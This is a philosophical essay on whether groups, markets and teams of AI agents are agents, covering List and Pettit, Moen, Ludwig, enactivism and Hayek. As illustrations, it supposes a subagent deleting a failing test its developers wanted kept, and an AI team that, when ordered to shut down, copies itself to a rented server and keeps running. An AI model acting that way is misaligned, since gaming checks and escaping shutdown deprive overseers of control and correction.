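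Other combinations are possible. Botting, in *Collectives as Theoretical Entities*, counts groups as entities on the same footing as individuals, but keeps methodological individualism and denies that a group can be an agent. Stoutland (2008) thinks that many groups are real in their own right and not secondary to individuals at all. An argument for one of the three claims therefore may not support the others. In particular, composition does not imply eliminativism. A clock, for example, consists only of its parts but tells the time, which none of them does.

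The sociologist Max Weber is the classic source of methodological individualism. Schmid concludes in *Plural Action* that Weber thought collective agency was incompatible with each individual being an agent in their own right. That worry applies to Rovane's example of a philosophy department, which takes over some of its professors' thoughts. It has less force against List and Pettit's account, in which every member remains a whole agent.

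### Many agents of one event

The philosopher Kirk Ludwig begins with sentences about action, such as "They moved the bench", which can mean that each of them moved it separately or that they moved it together. In *Responsibility Magnets and Shelters in Institutional Action*, Ludwig (2025) takes the second meaning to be that there was one event, a movement of the bench, to which each of them and nobody else directly contributed. This analysis mentions several agents and one event, but no group agent made up of the movers.

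People can do something together in this sense without intending to, as when they warm the planet. They act together intentionally when each intends to contribute in line with a common plan, and the plan succeeds.

Institutions are harder to analyse in this way, because a company can outlast all its staff and one person's signature can commit everyone else. Ludwig explains how a company can outlast its staff by status roles, such as judge or captain, which a person can perform only because enough people accept that he or she has the role. Similarly, a bottle cap can serve as a chess pawn as long as both players treat it as the same pawn. Different people can hold a role at different times, and the institution acts through whoever holds its roles at the time. Ludwig sees "no need for a super-agent" to explain how an institution carries on a project as the people in those roles change.

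The signature is a case of proxy agency, in which what one person or group does counts as something another has done. For example, when a corporation's lawyers file bankruptcy papers, people say that the corporation has filed for bankruptcy (Ludwig, 2017, *Proxy Agency*).

If this analysis is right, true sentences about what a company did don't show that the company is an agent. But Ludwig, in *The Ontology of Collective Action*, says the question is whether such sentences require group agents, not whether any groups are agents. A group could still be an agent for other reasons.

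The analysis is also less helpful with beliefs. Suppose the ferry company's planning process leads to the conclusion that the island route will be profitable, although every director privately doubts it. Ludwig could say that the staff accept the conclusion for the purposes of their work. But if that acceptance responds to evidence and leads the company to open the route, a functionalist would call it the company's belief.

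The two approaches may suit different cases. Butterfill (2025) argues that some shared intentions reduce to individual ones while others need a group subject. Moving a bench together is a good case for reduction, but running a ferry company may not be.

### Moen's redundancy argument

Moen argues against List and Pettit more directly, using a principle of parsimony from Dennett under which we should ascribe no more intelligence, rationality or consciousness to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. If the members' beliefs and desires explain what a group does, ascribing further ones to the group is redundant.

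Moen accepts that majority votes can conflict and that a group may have to adopt a view that few of its members hold. But this does not show that the group controls what it believes, because individuals can control the result in two ways.

One is to set the agenda. Suppose reviewer B, who thinks the bug is real but the fix is bad, decides what the three reviewers vote on. If B mainly wants to stop the patch, B can call a single vote on shipping, which will fail. If B mainly wants the team to record that the bug is real, B can call separate votes on the two conditions, and both will pass. An observer might credit either result to the team's procedure, even though B chose that procedure.

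A member can also misreport its views, as B can do to block the patch. Moen argues that when members vote strategically, the outcome depends on what they care about, not on the procedure. The table shows this for B and for C, who thinks that the fix is good but that nobody has reproduced the bug.

| Procedure | B and C care most about whether to ship | B cares most about recording that the bug is real, and C that the fix passes |
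|---|---|---|
| Vote on the two conditions and apply the rule | Refuse | Ship |
| Vote on shipping | Refuse | Ship |

In the bottom right cell, B and C both vote to ship a patch they think the team should refuse. They do so because a team that ships must accept both conditions, including the one each cares about.

Members will often have such opportunities. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible outcomes, every procedure except dictatorship is open to manipulation. Franz Dietrich and List later proved a similar result for judgments on connected questions. *Collective Agency and Positive Political Theory* concludes that, because of agenda control and strategic voting, political theorists should keep analysing legislatures and parties through their members.

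But these theorems show only that someone could gain by misreporting in some situation, not that members usually do. The table also leaves out the case where B cares most about stopping the patch and C cares most about recording that the fix passes. If the team votes on the conditions, B falsely denies that anyone has reproduced the bug, C honestly denies it too, and the team refuses to ship. If the team votes on shipping, C joins A in favour, because this guarantees that the team accepts the fix, and the patch ships. The members' beliefs and preferences are the same under both procedures, so the choice of procedure can still decide the outcome when everyone votes strategically.

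### Is the procedure itself a fact about individuals?

List and Pettit's main reply to the sceptic is that members with the same attitudes can produce different group attitudes under different procedures. Moen answers that the procedure is part of the members' social environment. The members know about the procedure and act accordingly, so an explanation in terms of individuals can include it.

This answer defeats the reply if the reply is meant to show that group attitudes depend on something beyond individuals and their relations. Two teams with the same opinions but different procedures still differ at the level of their members, because members of one team treat a vote on the conditions as binding, while members of the other treat a vote on shipping as binding. List and Pettit should agree, since they think group attitudes supervene on members' contributions. The reply does refute the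 simpler view that a group's beliefs are just a summary of its members' beliefs, but Moen rejects that view too.

But Moen's answer does not establish eliminativism. The claim that procedures consist of facts about individuals is an instance of composition, which both sides accept. To conclude that groups have no attitudes, Moen also needs the premise that a system has no attitudes of its own if we can explain its behaviour through its parts. Given a complete enough neuroscience, that premise would imply that people have no beliefs either.

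Moen responds that people, unlike neurons, are strategic agents. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen says that the argument depends on this difference, and that group agency might be justified after all if individuals also consisted of several agents. Oddly, this means that if biologists found that some neurons pursued small goals of their own, the view that the ferry company has beliefs would become easier to defend, even though the company had not changed.

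Unlike neurons, the members of a group can act strategically. A director may hide a bad forecast to protect a favourite project. If the company's forecasts regularly depend on which director is best at office politics, they do not track the evidence and are poor candidates for beliefs. But they may track it well if auditors catch most of the distortions. Strategic behaviour is therefore a reason to examine each group, but not to rule out group agents altogether.

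Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how such a group could begin. Pettit thinks people form a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but it is hard to see how they could do that unless the group were already an agent. The best answer seems to be that they do it through joint action, as when several founders sign a company's articles. In that case, individuals choose the first procedure, as Moen would expect, but later choices may depend on policies the company adopted long before its present members joined.

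### One explanation for many sets of members

Another reply to the sceptic is that a single group-level explanation can cover many different arrangements of members. For example, the ferry company's wish for profit explains its August sailings whoever is on the board.

Spiegel thinks this shows only that talk of group agents is convenient. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas far more simply than an account of its particles does, yet physicists can derive them from statistical mechanics, which deals with the particles. Spiegel suggests that AI-assisted research may similarly let researchers describe more and more collective behaviour in terms of individuals.

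The comparison with gases supports List and Pettit at least as much as it supports Spiegel. Physicists derive the gas laws from the motion of particles and still hold that gases have pressure. The pressure in a tyre explains why it burst, and the same pressure would have burst it however the individual molecules had been moving. Similarly, a full account of the directors and planners might explain what the company's belief consists in without showing that the company has no belief.

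Spiegel is right that an economical description is not enough to make a group an agent, since "the traffic is heavy" is economical and does not make the traffic an agent. The description also has to ascribe representations and goals to the group, and something in the group has to function as those representations and goals.

Spiegel also objects that List and Pettit assume the group mind they set out to establish. When majority votes conflict, we could simply say that the group has failed to form a view. This is a good objection to any argument that infers a group mind from conflicting votes alone, but it does not apply to a group that resolves the conflict and acts on the result.

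List and Pettit's remaining argument is that we need group agents to make sense of holding organisations responsible. Spiegel replies with the example of the fine of about $5 billion that American regulators imposed on Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy obtained the data of millions of users. The cost of such a fine may fall on employees and investors who knew nothing about the scandal. That may be a reason to punish differently, but it does not show whether Facebook had goals. The usefulness of fining companies does not show this either, so neither side's argument helps its case much.

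### Three kinds of fiction

People who deny that groups are agents usually still talk as if groups were agents. Pettit distinguishes three ways such talk might be a useful fiction and rejects all of them for properly organised groups, while Moen defends all three.

Talk of group agents might be an expressive fiction, a brief way of describing the members. The nineteenth-century legal philosopher John Austin used such talk for brevity, and Anthony Quinton called it plainly metaphorical. Pettit agrees that it is only a figure of speech when applied to the bond market and the electorate. But if a group has to depart from its members' views to stay consistent, a statement of its beliefs cannot be a summary of theirs. Moen replies that the statement may instead reflect the outcome that the members, or whoever set the agenda, preferred among those available. The shorthand view originally claimed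 that "The company believes that the route will pay" describes what the company's members believe, and on Moen's account it would not.

In a pragmatic fiction, people treat whoever represents the group as its voice, often to give a decision more authority. Pettit finds this view in Thomas Hobbes, who thought that an assembly could speak for a group by majority vote. Pettit objects that majorities can contradict themselves on connected questions, a problem Hobbes did not see. The objection does not apply when a single ruler speaks for the group, but Pettit and Moen agree that the group's attitudes are then just the ruler's.

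Finally, group agency might be a theoretical fiction. Scholars of international relations often model a country as wanting to cut its defence budget if it believes a rival will do the same, but few of them think countries literally have beliefs. Pettit answers that if a group fits such a model reliably, in many contexts and over time, and can make and keep commitments, its agency is not fictional. Moen thinks this is not enough if we can also explain the group's behaviour through its members.

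Pettit's answer is weak if it relies only on the model's success, since the puppet controlled from Mars would also fit a model of an agent. It is stronger if we can also find the states the model describes. For example, the ferry company's forecast is in its planning system and changes when new surveys arrive. If someone altered it, the company would hire different ships. A scholar's assumption about what a country wants may not correspond to any such state in the country.

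### When the members may not have minds either

None of these replies can meet Manuel Velasquez's demand that an agent have intrinsic intentionality. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as beliefs and purposes are. In Fourie's summary, Velasquez holds that a person's intentionality is intrinsic because beliefs and purposes literally reside in the person's conscious mind. He says a group has only as-if intentionality, meaning that either we describe the group by analogy with a person or someone, such as a legislator, declares that we should treat it like one.

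No decision procedure will give the ferry company a conscious mind, so it fails this test. But the test is sound only if real beliefs require consciousness, which many functionalists deny.

Velasquez's test supports the sceptic about human groups, because the members pass it and the group does not. In a team of AI agents, the members may fail it too. Unless the running instances are conscious, the orchestrator and its subagents have only as-if intentionality, so the sceptic cannot say that the team's apparent goals really belong to its members.

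A skeptic who denies that a team of AI subagents is an agent because it is not conscious could conclude that the only agents involved are the developers and users. But if a subagent deletes a failing test that the developers and users all wanted it to keep, their intentions do not explain the deletion. The skeptic could instead accept as-if agency as good enough for the subagents, but could then no longer reject the team just because it is not conscious.

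Moen's principle of parsimony raises a similar question, though it does not depend on consciousness. We could describe a subagent as a program that repeatedly feeds text to a neural network. If the possibility of a lower-level explanation were enough to rule out agency, the subagent would not be an agent. If we call it an agent because that explains its behaviour better, we have to apply the same test to the team.

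Some of the sceptic's other arguments become stronger for AI teams. Developers can log every instruction, message and action in a team, whereas the minutes of a board meeting leave out most of what the directors were thinking. So the detailed account of individuals that Spiegel hopes for in human groups is often available for AI teams. Agenda control is also easy to find, because an orchestrator, or the developer who wrote its instructions, decides which questions the subagents receive.

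Strategic voting may matter less in some groups of AI systems. If a developer starts three AI reviewers with the same instructions for one patch, they may have no reason to misreport their views, but agents that work for rival owners could have many reasons to do so.

Ludwig's account of roles needs some adjustment as well. He distinguishes roles that people are supposed to accept, such as being a judge, from those that others impose on them, such as being a prisoner of war. A subagent receives its role in its instructions, and it is not clear whether following them counts as accepting the role. If it does not, the developers' and users' acceptance may be what sustains the team's structure, and an account of the team in terms of individuals would have to include those people.

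Even a complete log does not show whether the group or its individual members best explain an action. Suppose the log shows that a subagent deleted a failing test after reading the team's plan. To find out whether the subagent or the plan made the difference, the developer still has to rerun the task, first with a different subagent and then with a different plan.

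## Must an agent define and maintain itself?

The developer of an AI team usually decides which agents belong to it, gives it a goal and pays for the computers it runs on. The team could still be an agent by most of the conditions discussed so far, as Pettit's tidying robot is. Enactivists would disagree. Their approach to cognitive science explains minds by starting from how living things maintain themselves, and they hold that an agent must set its own boundary and act on its own needs.

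### Three conditions and a bacterium

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for being an agent. They regard each as necessary and all of them together as sufficient:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, so its boundary does not depend on an observer.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system, more than its surroundings, changes how the two affect each other.
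- Normativity: the system makes these changes according to norms that arise from its own needs, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. Its chemistry builds and repairs the membrane that separates it from the water. It moves by changing how its flagella, the threads that propel it, rotate. Finding sugar counts as success for the bacterium itself, because its chemistry would stop without food. The paper compares it with cases that fall short:

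| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no |
| A person's tremor in Parkinson's disease | yes | yes | no |
| A kitten whose mother warms it | yes | no | yes |
| A bacterium swimming towards sugar | yes | yes | yes |

The tremor comes from the person but doesn't serve any of their norms. The kitten needs the warmth, but its mother provides it.

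Asymmetry is the hardest condition to state exactly. It can't depend on who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind carries it. Nor can we just measure which side has more influence at each moment, since a diver and someone who has slipped off the same cliff fall in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues use three equations instead:

d*S*/d*t* = *F<sub>Q</sub>*(*S*, *E*)

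d*E*/d*t* = *G<sub>Q</sub>*(*S*, *E*)

Δ*p* = *H<sub>T</sub>*(*S*), where *p* is part of *Q*

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of its surroundings, and *Q* is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations treat the system and its surroundings alike. In the third, the system changes some of those conditions during some period *T*. The diver does this by jumping, after which gravity pulls the diver down. According to the paper, a modeller can often choose what to treat as a condition and what to treat as an ordinary variable, so the equations still depend partly on the observer.

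### Operational closure and precariousness

For a system to have a boundary of its own, something has to hold it together whether or not anyone is looking. The enactivist answer is a network of processes that keep one another going. The network has operational closure if every process in it depends on at least one other and enables at least one other. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, gives the example of a protocell, a simple precursor of a living cell, with three reactions:

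- A → B + W
- B → C + M
- C + F → 2A

F is food from outside and W is waste. M forms a membrane, which keeps the other chemicals together and controls how fast food enters. Each reaction uses something that another produces. The food supply is not part of the network, because the reactions depend on it but do not produce it.

The network is also precarious, meaning that each process would run down without the others. If the second reaction makes too little M, the membrane fails. If the membrane lets in too little food, the reactions stop, and if it lets in too much, the protocell bursts. The membrane therefore ought to grow at a certain rate if the protocell is to last, and enactivists find the first norms in requirements like this. A crystal has no such norms, because it can persist without doing anything once it has formed.

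An agent must adapt as well as sustain itself, which means changing how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. A tornado sustains its own pattern for a while, but it is not an agent because it cannot adapt when the weather changes.

Barandiaran and colleagues think that such a network need not be chemical and that habits or social processes might form one too, so they regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary. They left collective agency for later work.

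### Two friends and a painting firm

Lewis-Martin, who criticised Rovane for modelling agency on human beings, applies closure and precariousness to groups. One test case is the philosopher Raimo Tuomela's example of John and Jane, who agree to paint their house together. Tuomela counts them as a group agent because they and others take them to be a group. Lewis-Martin disagrees because neither person's work sustains the other's. If John hurts his arm, Jane can carry on painting.

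Suppose they start a painting firm instead. John finds the customers and agrees the prices, and Jane paints. If John stops, Jane soon has nothing to paint, and if Jane stops, the booked jobs go undone and the money runs out. Lewis-Martin thinks that this firm could be an agent, and that we could easily call it one if hired successors could keep it running without John and Jane. A booking program could take over John's job, since the account concerns what the processes do for one another, not what carries them out. But if John left and Jane did both jobs, there would be only one agent, Jane.

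Closure depends on how the firm's people are replaced, not just on whether they can be. The owner of a car can replace all its tyres, but no tyre keeps another going. If the firm's income pays for an advertisement and its manager hires a new painter, the firm's own processes have maintained the painter's role. If John's aunt finds and pays every new painter as a favour, the role survives, but the firm has not maintained it.

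Interdependence alone may also be too permissive a test for agency. Lewis-Martin counts bathers who form a human chain to rescue a swimmer as an agent, because the chain breaks if someone in the middle lets go. On this account, how long a group lasts does not matter, so the bathers count even though they disband after the rescue. But it is hard to see how saving the swimmer meets a need of the chain. The bacterium's success keeps it alive, whereas the chain ends as soon as it succeeds. The bathers may have individuality in the enactivist sense, but it is doubtful that they have normativity.

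It is also hard to tell from self-maintenance where a group ends. The ferry company brings guests to the island's hotels, and the hotels give people a reason to take the ferry. If either closed, the other might go out of business. This mutual dependence makes them look like one system, although the hotel owner is plainly not part of the ferry company. Lewis-Martin says that a business needs its customers without including them, but closure does not explain why they are excluded when the dependence is mutual. French and Collins's test, which looks at who has a role in the group's decisions, excludes the hotel owner more easily, so self-maintenance has not replaced decision procedures as a way of finding a group's boundary.

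### Can a group produce itself?

*I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk 2024) argues that groups can meet all three conditions without being alive. Members create the group's norms by talking to one another, so nobody outside has to impose them. The norms shape what the members do, and those actions maintain the norms.

John Mingers objected that a group cannot be self-producing the way a cell is, because it does not produce its members. People can also join and leave as they like and belong to many groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided the problem by treating communications as the parts of a social system, with each communication leading to others. Mingers replied that Luhmann had not explained how communications arise from the people who take part in them.

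A less drastic answer is possible, because Barandiaran and colleagues define agency in terms of processes, not the material that carries them out. The ferry company did not produce its captain, but by hiring, training and paying captains, it does produce the steady captaining of its ships, the process its other work depends on.

Tomczyk also reports Fred Cummins's point that if we treat the kitten and its mother as one system, the warming comes from inside the system and serves its needs, so the pair seems to meet every condition. Tomczyk accepts that observers can draw boundaries in different places for different purposes. This makes it easier for groups to qualify as agents, but it weakens the claim that an agent sets its own boundary.

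Tomczyk holds that a group meets the conditions because its living members' activity gives it its drive and values. That argument does not apply to a team of AI agents, and Tomczyk leaves open whether a wholly artificial system could qualify. An AI team can answer Mingers's objection better than a firm can, because an orchestrator can produce new members by starting subagents as needed, even if it cannot produce the model they run on.

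### Agents whose parts are not agents

Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, separate three arrangements that are easy to confuse:

- In a multi-agent system, several agents interact, but the whole is not an agent. They place flocks of birds here.
- A multi-system agent is an agent whose parts are not agents.
- A multi-agent agent is an agent whose parts are agents too. Insect colonies are their clearest example, and they think that institutions may also qualify.

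Engineers use "multi-agent system" for any set of interacting programs with functions of their own. Stapleton and Froese hold that neither the programs nor the whole system meets the enactivist conditions for agency, because they do not mark themselves off from their surroundings and their goals do not serve their own persistence. Engineers might one day build a collective that meets these conditions, but unless its programs met them too, it would be a "multi-system agent", a single agent made of systems that are not agents themselves.

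*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the same conditions to language models and concludes that they are not autonomous agents. A model lacks individuality because people, not its own activity, build it and keep it running. It is also unclear whether the individual would be the text, the fixed operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever the text is about. The model lacks normativity because its developers choose the measure of error that guides its training, and because nothing it does puts its existence at risk. It partly meets the asymmetry condition. It waits for a prompt, but each piece of its output becomes part of its next input and so helps determine what it does later.

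They also claim that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, and they take this as a sign that it lacks norms. This is weak evidence, since they also report that developers now build self-evaluation into reasoning models. But the argument about existence does not depend on this evidence, and *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) accepts their overall conclusion.

Barandiaran and Almendros's verdict on single models does not settle whether a collective could be an agent. A bacterium is an agent although none of its molecules is, and closure belongs to the whole network rather than to any part of it. Barandiaran and Almendros discuss multi-agent interaction as a way developers extend a model, along with memory, planning, self-evaluation and tools. They think these extensions can strengthen asymmetry but supply neither individuality nor normativity. That seems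 right for a team that a developer starts, funds and stops, but it does not show that every possible collective of language models would fail to be an agent.

They also acknowledge that language models would easily count as agents if minds consist in processing representations. Their conclusion therefore holds only for someone who already accepts the enactivist conditions.

### What would an AI collective have to do?

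Suppose a team of AI agents repairs programs for paying customers. One agent finds the customers and another does the repairs. A third sends the invoices, rents the servers they all run on, and restarts any agent that crashes. If the repairs stop, the income stops, the rent goes unpaid and the team shuts down. This team has closure and precariousness for much the same reason as the painting firm. The insurance pipeline does not, because the letters drafted by its last component do nothing to keep the first component running.

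*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) applies the three conditions to an autonomous agent on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, but treats normativity only as an economic precondition. Normativity requires more than an income. A profitable vending machine covers its costs but does not qualify, because it does nothing differently when its income falls. The repair team would have to notice that money was short and respond, perhaps by switching to a cheaper model or looking for other customers. It would also need different responses to different threats. If the company that rents out the servers were about to close, earning more would not help, and the team would have to move its files. *OpenLife* (2026) uses a similar standard to study language-model agents, defining lifelike autonomy as acting in ways that contribute to one's own continued existence.

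Suppose the team saves money only because its developer told it always to keep enough for next month's rent. That norm could still be the team's own. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms to come from outside, as social norms do, provided that the individual internalises them and is affected by whether it meets them. The team might be affected in this way, since it might stop running if it broke the rule. But Barandiaran and colleagues also require the system as a whole to do the regulating, not a separate part that follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest. A script that cuts spending whenever the balance falls below $1,000 would fail this requirement, but an orchestrator that revises its plans in response to the other agents' reports might meet it.

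Barandiaran declines to start a theory of agency from machines, partly because they need humans to design them and keep them in existence. The repair team would certainly need people to run power stations and replace broken hardware, but the ferry company needs them too, and a plant needs the sun. The relevant question seems to be whether the system's own activity secures what it needs. A team that earns its rent meets this test, while a team whose developer pays the rent regardless of what the team does is more like the kitten.

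Backups raise a further doubt. A bacterium falls apart when its chemistry stops for good, but if the team's rent goes unpaid, a copy of its files may survive, and someone could restart it years later. The copy does not disqualify the team, because the definition requires only that the processes run down. Still, if someone always restarted the team, running out of money would hardly threaten it.

### A mark of life or a mark of agency?

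Most AI teams do not maintain themselves. An orchestrated team that repairs a large program, for example, stops when it has finished and does nothing to prolong its existence. It seems odd to deny that the team pursued a goal just because it did not try to survive, so self-maintenance looks more like a feature of life than of agency.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes the standard conception, which explains action by the agent's intentions, not its survival. It adds that beings incapable of intentional action also seem to show genuine agency. The bacterium could therefore be a simpler kind of agent, and other agents would not have to resemble it.

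Some groups even pursue goals that bring about their own end. Suppose islanders form an association to get a bridge built to the mainland. It has a budget and an elected committee, and its constitution dissolves it on the day the bridge opens. As an enactivist could point out, the association must maintain itself in the meantime by collecting subscriptions and replacing committee members who leave, but it does so in order to get the bridge built.

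Enactivists reply that if a system does not maintain itself, its goals belong to its designer. The tidying robot is no worse off if it knocks a bottle to the floor, though its designer may be disappointed. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes this point about reinforcement learning, in which the program evaluates its actions by a reward that someone else has defined. Barandiaran and colleagues also say that researchers should not treat a system that only optimises an externally fixed function as a model of agency.

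They defend individuality with an argument that draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas. If the robot is a single thing only because an observer treats it as one, we have to ask what makes the observer a single thing. Appealing to a second observer raises the same question about that observer, so at some point there must be an individual that defines itself. This shows that some individuals must define themselves, as people do, but not that every agent must.

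The reply about goals confuses where a goal came from with what it does now. Suppose the robot's designer comes to prefer bottles lying flat but never reprograms it. The robot will go on standing them up, and to predict this we need to know its goal, not the designer's. Enactivists are right that nothing is at stake for the robot. This would matter a great deal if we were asking whether anyone could harm or benefit it, but a system can pursue a goal in light of how it represents the world even if nothing is at stake for it.

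The choice of standard could matter in practice for AI teams. Suppose two teams are equally good at forming plans and carrying them out, and their developers order both to shut down. One stops, while the other copies itself to a server it has rented elsewhere and keeps running. The team that escaped has the better claim to be an agent by the enactivist standard, but the team that stopped may be just as much an agent by List and Pettit's conditions.

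## Why is a market not an agent?

Pettit's unsettled bond market is easy to classify as an aggregate, since none of the traders would choose the turbulence. Markets that work well are harder to classify because they move scarce goods to people who can make good use of them, often as sensibly as a planner could, even though nobody is in charge.

Hayek (1945) explained in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge an economy depends on is spread over everyone in it. One person knows of a half-empty ship and another of an idle machine, and no central office could collect all such facts in time to use them. Prices pass on the small part of this knowledge that other people need.

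His example is a shortage of tin. Suppose a mine closes. The factories it supplied try to buy tin elsewhere, and the price rises. A soup company's cans now cost more, so it switches to glass jars, which raises the price of jars too. A jam maker in another country, who has never bought tin, then moves to larger jars to save glass. She has not heard about the mine, and she would have done the same if it had stayed open and someone had found a new use for tin.

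Hayek writes that "the whole acts as one market" even though none of its members surveys the whole field. He adds that a single mind with all the information might conceivably have reached the same solution. If so, it may seem arbitrary to call that mind an agent but not the market.

### Prices, equilibrium and purpose

A price has some features of a representational state, but we don't need to attribute a goal to the market to explain how people respond to it. The price of tin rises when tin becomes scarce, and this changes how much tin people use, much as the tidying robot's internal state varies with the bottle and steers its wheels. But one goal determines what the robot does about a fallen bottle, whereas buyers and sellers respond to a higher tin price according to their own goals. The soup company buys less, a mine owner digs more, and a speculator may buy because she expects a further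 rise.

A market's tendency to return to equilibrium is not enough to show that it has a goal, though equilibrium is the most likely candidate. In equilibrium, people want to buy exactly as much as others want to sell. If the price is too high, goods go unsold and sellers lower it. A marble in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom after a push, and it has no goal. Something that pursues a goal should also be able to find another route when the usual one is blocked.

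*Is the Invisible Hand an Agent?*, a forum post, points out that we talk of the invisible hand when markets resist control and adapt to suppression. If a government caps the price of tin, dealers may sell it illegally, or sell it only to customers who also buy overpriced copper. Each dealer's profit is enough to explain this, even though the market looks as if it is finding another route. A better test would be whether the market gets past an obstacle that no individual profits from removing. In the ferry company, somebody has the job of dealing with such obstacles, but nobody has that job in an ordinary market.

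Economists have also proved that, under ideal conditions, a competitive equilibrium is efficient, meaning that nobody could be better off without somebody else being worse off. This welfare theorem does not imply that anything aimed at that result. A soap film takes the shape with the smallest area its frame allows without having any aims. Efficiency also does not single out one outcome for a market to aim at, because an economy in which one person owns almost everything can be efficient. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, adds that everyone in the textbook model takes prices as given, so the model does not specify who changes them.

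### A market that stalls

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen when nobody is responsible for making a market work. The study used AI traders to repeat a classic experiment with human traders that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Each of 11 buyers and 11 sellers had a private price limit between $0.75 and $3.25. A buyer's profit was its limit minus the price it paid, and a seller's was the price it received minus its limit. At the equilibrium price of $2.00, six trades would take place and the traders would gain $7.50 in total, the maximum possible.

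Nobody told the traders about the $2.00. Each received its own limit, the best current offers and the history of earlier ones, along with instructions to maximise its own profit. A program repeatedly picked a random trader, which could then make an offer, and a sale took place as soon as a bid met an asking price. Each round lasted up to 300 turns, and each trader could buy or sell one unit in it.

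The table compares the first round with the fifth, averaged over ten runs for each AI model. The spread measures how far prices typically were from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00. Efficiency is the share of the $7.50 that the traders obtained. The comparison does not include this figure for Smith's traders.

| Traders | Trades | Spread | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 → 6.2 | 27.6 → 11.7 | 0.79 → 0.91 |
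| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 → 3.5 | 20.1 → 15.6 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 → 4.1 | 24.7 → 28.1 | 0.83 → 0.72 |
| Smith's human traders | 5 → 6 | 11.8 → 3.5 | – |

The smallest model came closest to equilibrium, though Struski and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to test the effect of size. The GPT-5.4 traders did worst. They usually improved on the best offer by one cent and waited until the gap between buyers and sellers had almost closed. As a result, many rounds ended before they had traded. In the worst round they obtained only 36% of the possible gains.

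Struski and colleagues acknowledge that more turns might have helped. But if the market had been an agent with the goal of realising those gains, something in it should have responded to the failure, for example by getting the traders to move in larger steps. Every trader could see past offers but used them only to plan its own next bid. The human market's success is not evidence of a collective goal either, since Smith's traders also knew only their own limits.

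Changing the members' goals can greatly change a market's outcomes. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) studied AI sellers that, like mechanics or doctors, know better than their customers what the customers need. Rates of overcharging and inadequate treatment came close to either zero or 100%, depending on the objective the researchers gave the sellers.

### Two buyers without a common preference

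Markets also lack a procedure for resolving conflicts. If a woman expects a share to rise and a man expects it to fall, their disagreement gives her a reason to buy it from him, and both can keep their beliefs afterwards. In a group agent, the same disagreement would be a reason to look at the evidence again.

A group's purchases can be inconsistent even when each member's choices are consistent. Suppose two AI purchasing agents, A and B, each have $30 a week to spend on processor hours and storage. In the first week, an hour costs $1 and a unit of storage costs $2. In the second week, the prices are reversed.

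| | A buys | B buys | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 12 hours, 9 storage | 0 hours, 15 storage | 12 hours, 24 storage |
| Week 2 | 15 hours, 0 storage | 9 hours, 12 storage | 24 hours, 12 storage |

A's choices are consistent. In the first week A could have bought 15 hours for $15 but chose 12 hours and 9 units of storage, so A prefers that bundle. A did not buy the bundle again in the second week because it would have cost $33. B's choices are consistent for the same reason, with the weeks reversed.

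Together the two agents have $60. In the first week they bought 12 hours and 24 units of storage, although 24 hours and 12 units would have cost only $48. In the second week they bought 24 hours and 12 units, although the first week's combination would then have cost only $48. A single buyer who made these choices would have to prefer each combination to the other. So the pair has no consistent preference between the two combinations, and neither agent has made a mistake it could correct.

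The example is contrived, because both agents buy more of an item after its price doubles. But such inconsistencies do not depend on odd buyers. In a real market, people own some of what they trade, so a change in prices also changes how much they can spend. Economists therefore study excess demand, which is what people want to have minus what they already own. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s that only three properties of a rational consumer's excess demand are sure to carry over to the total:

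- it changes smoothly, without jumps, as prices change;
- at any prices, the things people want to buy are worth as much as the things they want to sell;
- only relative prices matter, so doubling every price changes nothing.

Debreu showed that rational consumers could produce any pattern of total demand with these properties, even one as inconsistent as the pair's purchases, as long as no price is too close to zero. Mantel showed that this holds even if the share of the budget each consumer spends on each good depends only on prices, not on the size of the budget. With a fixed budget, such consumers never buy more of a good because its price has risen.

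Macroeconomists often avoid this problem by assuming that all consumers together behave like one rational consumer, the representative agent. Kirman thinks this idea "deserves a decent burial". One of his objections resembles the causal test, which a one-agent model passes only if it still predicts correctly after an intervention. For example, if a regulator limits how much investors may borrow to buy shares, and the limit affects only some of them, a representative agent that matched all investors' combined choices before may not match them afterwards.

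Kirman also describes an example by Michael Jerison in which the representative consumer prefers one situation to another, while every real consumer has the opposite preference. This is a good reason not to base policy on the representative's preferences, but it is not a reason to deny that a group is an agent, because a group agent can also reach a conclusion that all its members reject.

### Is a market a committee?

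A dealer might try to exploit A and B by swapping one week's total for the other week's and back again, charging a small fee each time. A single buyer with circular preferences might keep paying. But A and B will each refuse any exchange that leaves them worse off, so the dealer cannot make them both poorer by repeating the swaps.

Theorists often argue that a system will act like an agent with a utility function if nobody can exploit it. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that a market can be unexploitable without having a utility function, because its choices also depend on who owns what. He proposed treating a market as a committee whose members, or subagents, must all agree to any change.

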